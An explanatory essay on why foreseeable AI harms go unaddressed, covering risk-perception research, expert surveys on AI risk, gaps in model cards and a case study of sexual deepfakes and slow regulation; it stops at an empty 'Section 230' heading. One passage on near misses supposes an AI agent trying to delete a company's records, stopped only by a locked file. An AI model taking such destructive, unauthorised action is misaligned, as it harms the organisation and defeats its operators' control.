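# Why visible and probable AI risks go unaddressed

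## What counts as a known risk left unaddressed

Some harms from artificial intelligence hardly surprise the people who study it. Fraudsters have used deepfakes, AI-made videos that imitate real people, to take thousands of dollars from immigrants to Canada. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) pairs this scam with a warning from the documentation of a video-generating model. The warning that the model "outputs realistic faces" was accurate but didn't help anyone trying to stop a fraud.

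An unaddressed risk is a harm that somebody publicly warned of, that informed people judged likely, that someone could have at least partly prevented, and that still drew little action for its size. Such risks are not unique to AI, and most of the vocabulary for them comes from writers on business, terrorism, floods and climate. Why they persist is disputed. People may misjudge the danger, organisations may get used to it, competitors may fear falling behind, politicians may gain nothing by acting, or waiting may have been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

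### Gray rhinos, black swans and predictable surprises

Michele Wucker, an American writer on economic crises, coined the term gray rhino for a highly probable, high-impact threat that people neglect. In *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?* (Jaye, 2017), she describes it as a two-ton horned animal heading straight for you, which you can still choose to do something about. Unlike the proverbial elephant in the room, which nobody mentions, people talk freely about gray rhinos but carry on as before.

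The black swan is the opposite case. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, uses the phrase for a rare event that takes people by surprise, has a major effect, and seems explainable only afterwards. If a harm was a black swan, the lack of preparation for it needs no special explanation. But a single event can involve both known risks and surprise. In Wucker's reading of the 2008 financial crisis, people had warned about each of several dangers, but the dangers interacted and produced a crash that was far bigger than any one of them and whose size was very hard to predict.

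In the same interview she placed AI among the "unidentified" rhinos, where nobody is sure what the problem is. The only effect she considered certain was large disruption to job markets. That category seems fair for AI as a whole in 2017, but it is too broad for a single harm such as deepfake fraud, where the mechanism and the victims are clear enough.

*Predictable Surprises*, by the management scholars Bazerman and Watkins (2008; first published in 2004), offers a stricter idea. A predictable surprise catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to foresee the event and its consequences. Less formally, it is a worsening problem that some people know about but decision-makers do not prioritise until it becomes a crisis. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) takes four conditions from the book. Leaders know that the problem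 exists and will not solve itself. Members of the organisation can see it getting worse. Fixing it takes substantial resources now and brings no immediate benefit. People cling to a status quo that still functions, while a minority with something to lose works against change.

Irons applied these conditions to the flooding of New Orleans in 2005. In 2001, the Houston Chronicle had reported that the federal emergency agency ranked a New Orleans hurricane among the three most likely catastrophic disasters facing the country. Yet Louisiana's governor said after the flood that nobody had predicted the levees would fail in the way they did. Bazerman's 2006 article *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* treats it as normal to be almost certain that a large disaster is coming but uncertain about its details.

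That standard is generous to whoever gives the warning. An engineer can act on "this wall will give way because the soil under it is weak" but not on "a big storm will flood the city." The most contestable part of the idea is probably how specific a warning has to be before ignoring it counts as neglect.

### Where a response fails, and why

Bazerman and Watkins break prevention into three steps. Recognition means seeing that a threat is emerging. Prioritisation means ranking it high enough to deserve attention now. Mobilisation means putting money, people and authority behind a response. Bazerman argues that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Clinton administration had recognised the weakness of airport security, since a commission under Vice President Gore had described it, but had not made it a priority. He argues that the Bush administration then failed to recognise it. On climate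 change, he thinks the Bush administration failed to prioritise the problem and used its professed doubts about the science as political cover.

Known risks that go unaddressed need different remedies from risks nobody has noticed. More research may help a government that has not noticed a risk, but it does little for one that has noticed it and given next year's budget a higher priority.

It can be hard to tell whether someone failed to see a risk or saw it and failed to act. In the Harvard Gazette's *Seeing what leaders miss* (2014), Bazerman recalls his own lapse as an expert witness in a US government lawsuit against the tobacco industry. Shortly before he was due to testify, he felt pressure from the government side to weaken his written testimony. The request bothered him, but he was busy and did nothing. He realized it might have been witness tampering only six weeks later, when he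 read that another expert had reported the same pressure. He thinks such lapses often fall somewhere between failing to notice and failing to act.

As for causes, Bazerman and Watkins sort them into three families:

- Cognitive causes are habits of judgement, such as undue optimism, a self-serving view of who is to blame, heavy discounting of the future, and indifference to dangers that nobody has yet seen vividly.
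- Organisational causes lie in the way institutions divide up information and duty. Before the 2001 attacks the FBI, the CIA, the aviation regulator and the White House each held some of the relevant facts, and preventing such an attack was nobody's particular job. Nor do leaders earn much thanks for averting a disaster the public never knew about.
- Political causes come from people who gain by delay. A small group that cares intensely about an issue tends to outweigh a large public that cares mildly, and it can buy time with lobbying, donations or manufactured doubt, as tobacco companies did over smoking.

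Bazerman warns against choosing only one of these, as most people do when he asks them why leaders fail to act. His own scheme has the opposite weakness, because its three families and dozen mechanisms can account for nearly any failure after the fact. He argues that each cause played a role in the climate case but doesn't measure how much any of them contributed. The families are therefore more useful as a list of competing possible causes than as an explanation.

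### Four tests

Four questions give the definition firmer edges.

1. Was the warning specific and public? It should name the harm, the means and preferably the victims, and it should date from before the harm became common. "AI could be dangerous" fails.
2. Did informed people judge the harm likely? Calling something possible is a much weaker claim, and one can say it of almost anything.
3. Was a partial remedy available at the time? A complete cure is too much to ask. Bazerman's example is the cockpit door: airlines could have sealed every one on US flights before September 2001 for about $1 billion.
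4. Was the response small for the harm? One rough measure is the response lag, the time between the first well-documented public warning and the first binding measure against the harm. It is only rough, since a prompt law can be feeble and a voluntary fix can work.

Waiting may have been sensible if nobody had good reason to think a harm was likely, or if nobody knew what to do about it.

### The trouble with hindsight

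The cockpit doors also show how such tests can go wrong. Anyone who knows what the hijackers did will find it hard to believe that the remedy wasn't always obvious. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was.

The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, so most of them read a false one. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

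In all 24 comparisons across the events, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than those who had read no ending. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. In one version, the estimate for a British victory rose from 34% to 57%. The supposed ending also changed which facts students thought were important. Those who believed the British had won found a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" highly relevant, much more so than those who believed the Gurkas had won.

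Those students may have reasonably learned something from the outcome, so in a second experiment Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They mostly couldn't, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who hadn't known. In a third experiment, 94 students had to guess how other students, who hadn't been told the outcome, had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. This result bears most directly on blame because it suggests that people think past decision-makers could foresee the outcome more clearly than anyone could at the time.

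Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study with 890 participants that reproduced the second experiment and found a clear effect, and two studies, from 2024 and 2025, that did not. The large sample deserves some weight, but the effect should not be assumed to be ten points in every setting. Either way, a simple precaution is to judge a warning by documents written before the harm and to look at what else was competing for attention when they appeared.

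Fischhoff thought that hindsight also blocks learning. If a past event seems to have been obvious, the person who missed it looks incompetent, and there seems little reason to examine the rules and institutions that made it easy to miss. He quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor and observed that a signal is always clear after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it.

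Choosing only cases that ended in disaster leads to a related error. Suppose experts issue a hundred equally specific warnings and ten come true. A writer who studies only those ten will find an ignored warning behind each disaster and conclude that ignoring warnings is a mistake. The writer leaves out the ninety warnings that came to nothing, as well as dangers that were quietly dealt with in time. The leading examples in Bazerman and Watkins, the September 2001 attacks and the collapse of the energy company Enron, are both disasters that happened. Bazerman's climate article tests the idea more fairly, because he took his position before most of the predicted damage had occurred. Any account of neglected AI risks needs some false alarms and some prompt responses for comparison.

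### How experts rank AI risks

Hindsight cannot bias judgments about AI harms that have not yet happened on a large scale, but estimates of their likelihood rest on expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the following five years.

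Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like privacy and democratic norms. Assuming governments and organisations keep their existing practices, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. The average was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power, and about 17% for race pressure between developers.

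The experts also considered a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They judged every risk to be less severe in this scenario. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by about ten points to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from about 17% to 7% for race pressure. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power.

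These numbers are averages of a panel's beliefs, and nobody has measured how often such catastrophes occur. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each of them rated the risks closest to their own work. The definition of catastrophe is also lenient, at least for financial losses. It includes a loss of $100 billion, which is far more ordinary than a million deaths, so an expert thinking of money could give the same answer as one thinking of mass casualties. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues add that the 10% line is only a reference point, and that one cannot combine the 18 figures into an overall probability of catastrophe because the risks overlap.

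The study is decent evidence that informed people judge many AI harms likely, but weak evidence that a remedy is available. It left "pragmatic mitigations" almost undefined to avoid steering the answers, so each expert may have imagined a different set of measures. It also included no question about which measures would work.

The panel agreed more closely on who is vulnerable and who should act. It rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave them at most moderate responsibility for dealing with it. It assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This division can work. Airline passengers rely on others to inspect the engines, and mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible a reason to protect them. Saeri and colleagues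 judge the equivalents for AI to be new or missing. Much of the harm from a failure is therefore an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those whose decisions cause it.

### What developers list and what goes wrong

Rao and colleagues compared the AI risks that developers and researchers write about unprompted with harms that had already occurred. For developers, they used model cards, the short documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face, as of July 2024. For researchers, they used an MIT repository of 967 risks drawn from published frameworks. For actual harms, they used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms that held 869 incidents by January 2025. Contributors submit the reports, which come mostly from the news, and volunteer editors review them.

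The table gives the share of each source, in per cent, that fell under five kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and about technical failures and limitations (37%), which together make up about half of the recorded incidents. Malicious use accounted for only 4% of what they listed, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents.

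Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use. The case is strong for developers but looks overstated for researchers, at 17% against 22%. This is particularly so because a language model did much of the sorting, and malicious use was one of the categories where its labels most often differed from human ones. Misinformation is a better example of something researchers under-report.

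Shares like these also don't measure how common a harm is. The incident database relies on news reports, and journalists generally cover a deepfake of a politician but not a slow decline in the quality of office work. The researchers' heavy emphasis on social and economic harm may be foresight or may be misplaced, and a count of news stories can't show which.

Still, the developers' figures suggest that some failures happen at the first step, recognition, even when researchers have already described the danger in print. The model cards are further evidence, as only 14% of the roughly 461,000 cards had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. Of the 64,116 cards with one, 52,983 still contained the template's standard request to fill it in.

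## What experiments show about how people judge probable dangers

A developer who leaves the risk section of a model card blank may not have thought about the risk. Psychologists have studied for about fifty years why people overlook or play down dangers that others have described accurately. They have identified several habits of judgement that could each produce neglect, but the evidence is better for some than for others, and some do not apply to dangers that people already consider likely.

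### Dread and familiarity

People judge a risk by more than the number of people it is likely to hurt. In the 1970s and 1980s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on a range of qualities, then looked for ratings that rose and fell together. They found two clusters across many kinds of hazard and many groups of people. The first, dread, covers how threatening and frightening a hazard seems. The second, familiarity or "known risk", covers how well science understands the hazard, how well informed people feel about it and how soon they expect its consequences. On this account, a familiar and undramatic danger can get less attention than the harm it causes would justify.

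In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) applied the scheme to climate change and the new coronavirus. In April 2020, they randomly assigned 3,203 American adults to a short survey about one or the other. Respondents found the virus slightly more dreadful, thought scientists understood it less well, and felt they could do more about it themselves. But the two clusters did not separate neatly. For climate change, answers about familiarity clustered with answers about dread. A model based on Slovic's two dimensions came closest to an acceptable fit, but it used only seven of the 15 questions.

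Surveys have not found that people worry more about AI escaping human control than about everyday AI harms, although Slovic's scheme would suggest they would (see the dispute over AI catastrophe below). Many everyday harms would probably score low on dread. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent is a nuisance, and most people can see what went wrong, whereas a system that escapes human control is frightening and unfamiliar.

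### Optimism about oneself

People may also accept that a danger is real but think it will mostly happen to others. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances with their classmates' for 42 events, ranging from owning a home to getting lung cancer. On the whole, students rated their chances as better than average for the good events and lower than average for the bad ones. Someone with the same outlook could believe that deepfake fraud is common and still see no need to agree on a password with relatives.

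*Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note* (2011) shows that unbiased answers about personal risk can look overly optimistic for purely statistical reasons. For example, if a disease mainly strikes a small group at very high risk, most other people really are at below-average risk and are right to say so.

According to *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, people are too optimistic about rare bad events but too pessimistic about common ones. When they compare themselves with others, they tend to think mainly about their own chances. If an event is common, their own chances are high, so they conclude that they are more at risk than the average person. Optimism is therefore a decent explanation for why people ignore rare harms, but a poor one for why they ignore harms that nearly everyone expects to experience.

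### Learning from a clean record

People may make opposite choices about a risk depending on whether they read about it or experience it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of choices between two options that paid small amounts of real money. Half read a description of each option's outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press each one as often as they liked, for free, to see what it paid before making one choice for real money.

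In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who had read the odds, but only 28% of those who had learned about the options by pressing buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points in how often they chose the option with the better average payoff. In all six, the direction of the difference was consistent with students giving rare events too little weight when they relied on experience.

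Much of this comes from small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. On average across the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability, and many never saw it.

The same arithmetic applies to a tool that people use every day. Suppose an AI tool harms its user in 1 use out of 100, and each use is independent. The chance of getting through 50 uses unharmed is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%, so most people who have used the tool 50 times have never been harmed by it. Yet if a million people use it 50 times each, there will be about 500,000 harmful uses.

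| Rate of harm per use | Chance that one person sees no harm in 50 uses | Expected harms if a million people each use it 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 5,000 |

A user has some reason to trust a clean record. Fifty harmless uses are strong evidence that a tool fails less than one time in ten, because a tool that failed that often would have only about a 0.5% chance of producing such a record. But they are weak evidence about whether it fails one time in 100 or one in 10,000, a difference that matters greatly for a product with millions of users.

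The 36-point gap is larger than usual. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021), a review of later work, reports an average gap in experiments of this type of 18.7 points when people choose between a risky option and a safe one, and 7 points when both options are risky. Severity also makes some difference. In the experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people still acted as though rare events happened less often than they did, but less so when the rare outcome was also extreme.

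Hertwig and Wulff offer South Korea as an example from outside the laboratory. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and most South Koreans seem to have stopped taking much notice. But they responded quickly and forcefully to Covid-19, five years after their government badly mishandled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. This comparison doesn't prove much, because missiles and viruses differ in so many ways, but it fits the idea that people prepare for what has already hurt them.

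### Near misses

Experience can mislead people even when a disaster nearly happens. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, but rated the one who failed quite differently.

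In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley told one group about past near misses and didn't tell another. The people who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often, even though they had more reason to expect trouble. Dillon and Tinsley think the near misses made the situation feel safer without necessarily changing the probability of failure people would calculate. If so, someone can know the correct odds and still act as though failure were less likely.

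A later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin puts more weight on how people interpret a near miss. According to its abstract, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost occurred may become more careful.

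An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, accounts or websites. Suppose one tries to delete a company's records and fails only because somebody happened to have locked the file that morning. The staff could record that nothing was lost, or that the agent tried to destroy the data and was stopped only by luck. An organisation that keeps choosing the more comfortable first version may develop what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalisation of deviance, where breaches of a safety norm come to seem normal because no disaster follows.

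### Whether one worry pushes out another

Even someone who judges each danger correctly may not be able to worry about all of them. The psychologist Elke Weber, one of Hertwig's co-authors on the 2004 experiment, proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one problem falls as concern about another rises. Researchers in Britain and the United States found some early support for this when concern about climate change fell during the economic crisis that began in 2008.

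The Covid-19 pandemic was a harder test. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Three months into lockdown, 55% of them called climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, while 33% said the reverse.

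Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Worry had held steady while salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and sways decisions, had apparently dropped by more than half. Tweets are a crude measure of salience, but a separate analysis across several countries also found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic, though worry did not necessarily.

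Other tests have had mixed results. A Norwegian study found a small decline in climate concern during the pandemic, while a study of several European countries found an increase. Bostrom and colleagues found that people gave more support to policies on whichever threat, the coronavirus or climate change, they had just answered questions about, a sign that the two compete. They also found a sign of the opposite, since people who favoured action on one threat were more likely than others to favour action on the other.

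The most extreme test so far comes from Ukraine. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 adults from September and October 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale Russian invasion. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely. Of these, 56% were highly worried about suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years, compared with 44% of those least affected by the war. Adjusted for age, sex and region, the most affected group's odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times those of the least affected group.

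This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed pool of worry, but it doesn't establish that war makes people worry about the climate. The survey took place only once, and there were no pre-war answers from the same people. Someone who is generally anxious, or who tends to pick the top of every scale, would report both extreme effects from the war and great fear of storms. Also, people whom the war had affected substantially but not completely were no more worried than the least affected. On balance, worry doesn't seem to come in a fixed quantity, at least over a year or two, though attention seems much closer to fixed.

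### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

That distinction helps with one of the more bitter disputes about AI. Critics argue that warnings about AI wiping out humanity distract from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called such "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive. According to the editorial, they feed a race between nations, weaken calls for regulation, and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards such warnings as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies.

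*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article also raises the question of whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries decide which AI risk matters most.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. According to the critics, it does so by increasing hype and investment, putting executives in charge of the policy discussion, letting companies frame the debate around the future, and turning legislators towards systems that don't yet exist. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these causal links. Investment in generative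 AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the more likely cause is ChatGPT, which increased both the investment and the fear. They also point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

They concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Their defence is also incomplete, because a list of laws about present harms doesn't show how many more there would have been without the talk of extinction. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned over AI's extreme risks, so critics may want evidence from other sources.

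Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 from the United States. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

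The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero, so the earlier drop may well have been due to chance.

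In the third experiment, participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The similar impact ratings are hard to reconcile with a simple theory of dread, and they suggest that a ten-point scale doesn't capture the difference between a biased decision and the end of humanity.

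Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about biased software. Five headlines in one sitting can't reproduce years of news coverage, but the effect that critics feared should have shown up more clearly. The experiments don't settle the critics' larger complaint, which is about institutions. Regulators and foundations have limited staff and money, so work on one risk can leave less for another, even if individuals worry about both. Individual ratings of concern don't show how these institutions divide their money or their agendas.

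Testing that complaint would require tracking budgets, committee time and news coverage over several years. Swoboda and colleagues cite some early evidence that online searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew as fear of extinction spread. But funding can grow while its share of the total shrinks. The two causes probably compete for some scarce resources. There is little evidence so far for the stronger claim that talk of catastrophe is a main reason present harms are neglected.

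### Which AI failures people notice

If people learn mostly from experience, they should notice the failures that appear on their own screens. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans in 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* and found roughly this pattern. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, most based on real incidents. Half read only how somebody was using the chatbot and suggested what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong and judged how likely it was.

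Of the participants' suggestions about what could go wrong, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned invented information. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or companies' questionable ways of collecting data, even though both are common in published incident reports. Developers also tend to overlook malicious use, which Rao and colleagues seldom found in their model cards. The survey's design may explain part of the participants' result, because most scenarios asked them to imagine themselves as the user, and people don't readily imagine themselves committing a crime.

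Participants generally thought a failure was likely once the researchers described it to them, even when few had thought of it unprompted. Everyone who read about students getting the chatbot to write their essays called it very likely, though only about 20 people saw each version of a scenario. Participants tended to consider physical injury less likely than other harms. In an earlier survey that described chatbot risks more abstractly, people thought most of them were unlikely. Concrete stories apparently make risks seem more likely, so measures of public awareness depend a good deal on how the questions are worded.

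Asked who should deal with the harms, 48.9% of participants named governments or regulators, 46.7% AI companies, 11.6% users, and 7.1% the general public. They could name more than one group. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel divided responsibility similarly. The sample leaned towards people who like the technology. About 93% used at least one generative AI tool, and the few non-users were more likely to object to how companies had collected their data. Li and colleagues therefore don't present the figures as national estimates.

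### Why worry needs something else to become action

The experiments on rare events explain users' behaviour much better than companies'. Someone who has used a chatbot 50 times has a small sample. The company that runs it may handle millions of conversations a day, so a failure that few users ever see can still produce thousands of complaints. If the company's managers still don't know about the harm, the organisation has failed to collect the complaints or pass them on. The research on near misses applies to companies more easily, because some of the people who made the error worked for NASA.

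More public worry wouldn't necessarily help. In the earlier research that Błaszczyk and Dyczek review, people who had lived through floods or heatwaves were somewhat more concerned about the climate, but did not reliably change their behaviour or support climate policies more. Evensen and colleagues asked their panel about wildfires, floods, melting glaciers and climate protests, and found no significant relationship between having heard of these events and any change in how serious people thought climate change was.

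In Bazerman and Watkins's terms, most of this psychology is about recognition, and some of it bears on prioritisation. It can explain why people do not notice or feel a danger. It explains much less when people already rate a harm as likely, say that it worries them, and name governments and companies as responsible for dealing with it. If those bodies still do little, the cause is more likely to be what they would lose by acting and who would bear the harm if they didn't.

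## Sexual deepfakes: a harm recognised in 2017 and regulated years later

Sexual deepfakes are a good test of that explanation, because misperception can't account for much of the delay. They are AI-made images and videos, created without consent, that show real people naked or having sex. Hardly anyone defends them in public, and the first reports described the problem accurately. Yet the United States had no federal law against publishing them for more than seven years after those reports, and the European Union did not ban the tools that make them until December 2026.

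### The first reports

On 11 December 2017, the technology site Motherboard published Samantha Cole's *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here*. Cole had found a Reddit user pasting a film star's face onto a pornographic performer's body with machine learning. She warned that it would soon be "trivially easy" to fabricate believable videos of people doing things they never did.

By mid-January 2018, about a month after the warning, Reddit users had built an application that let others make deepfakes without doing the technical work, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. VICE's *The toxic online culture of AI assisted porn* reports that some users soon shared fakes of private citizens, including girls they had known at high school. The warning had therefore described the harm, the means and the victims before the harm was common.

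Platforms reacted first, and quickly. *The crackdown on AI-assisted fake porn is starting* (Cafolla, 2018) reported on 1 February that Reddit and the clip-hosting site Gfycat had begun taking the videos down. Reddit then closed the main forum. But people already had copies of the software, and the audience moved to dedicated websites.

*The State of Deepfakes* (2019), a report by the Amsterdam company Deeptrace, found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier, and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported that every pornographic video showed a woman. Four specialist sites had drawn more than 134 million views. In a blog post quoted by Rappler (2019), Deeptrace's chief executive said this market would keep growing "unless decisive action is taken".

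Deeptrace sold detection software, so it had a commercial interest in raising alarm. It also drew only on the English-speaking internet and counted only videos, not still images. The 96% figure therefore covers only the videos Deeptrace found in 2019, though people still quote it as if it described deepfakes in general. Despite these limits, the figure was a good enough warning to act on.

How long the response took depends on what counts as one.

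| Binding measure | Date | Time since Cole's report |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia extends its law on intimate images to fakes | July 2019 | 1 year 7 months |
| UK platforms' duties on illegal content apply | March 2025 | 7 years 3 months |
| Take It Down Act makes publication a US federal crime | May 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
| UK outlaws creating such images | February 2026 | 8 years 2 months |
| US platforms' removal duty applies | May 2026 | 8 years 5 months |
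| EU ban on nudification tools applies | December 2026 | Almost 9 years |

On the strictest reading, the response took less than two years, because Virginia had passed a law by then. But that law applied only to people who shared images in one state, and did not cover the tools that made the images or the websites that hosted them.

### From film stars to classmates

Early face-swapping required some patience. Later "nudify" services, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, made the abuse easy enough for children to commit. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had circulated fake nudes of them. A month later, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had done the same.

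Unlike a film star with lawyers and a publicist, a 14-year-old usually can't identify an anonymous account, pay for a lawsuit or get a platform's attention. One Texas teenager and her mother spent about nine months trying to get Snapchat to remove fake nudes that a classmate had made. The company removed them after Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in, and Cruz later introduced the Take It Down Act.

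### What the companies in between could do

Between the person who writes such software and the boy who uses it stand several companies, and each could have made the abuse harder.

App stores probably did the most. The Dutch online-safety organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps in Apple's or Google's store that were specifically aimed at making nudes, and concluded that the stores had apparently succeeded in banning them. Euronews' *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that people have downloaded deepfake porn apps more than 705 million times. Both can be true if that figure includes general photo and face-swapping apps, which some people misuse but many download for other purposes.

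Search engines did less. Offlimits found that a Google search immediately led to lists of nudify websites. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women, reports that Google promised in 2024 to remove or bury such links, and that research by the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar found it lagging behind. Doing better would probably take modest effort, since Google already processes copyright removal requests on a huge scale. Removing or burying the links might keep a curious schoolboy from finding the sites, though a determined user still would.

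Social networks gave sexual deepfake tools advertising space as well as an audience. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that Meta blocks searches for terms like "nudify" and has sued one provider for advertising on its platforms, but also cites research that the problem is still widespread on Meta's platforms.

Payment and hosting firms have unusual leverage, because a website can't easily replace them. The largest site for deepfake pornography closed in May 2025, and its operators blamed the withdrawal of a "critical service provider". A provider that withdraws loses one customer, but lawful adult businesses can lose more, because payment firms that want to avoid trouble may drop them too.

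Developers and hosts of AI models face the hardest technical problem. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can filter requests and results. Once it publishes the model, anyone can copy it and remove the filters. Even so, hosts could do more than they have. The model-sharing site Hugging Face forbids non-consensual sexual imagery, but The Next Web reports that only 3% of the applications the research group AI Forensics audited there moderated their own output.

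None of these companies could have ended the abuse alone, which gave each an excuse to wait for the others. More importantly, none of them suffered the harm. A company that hired moderators or turned away customers would bear the cost, and the benefit would go to women and girls who were mostly not its customers.

### Section 230

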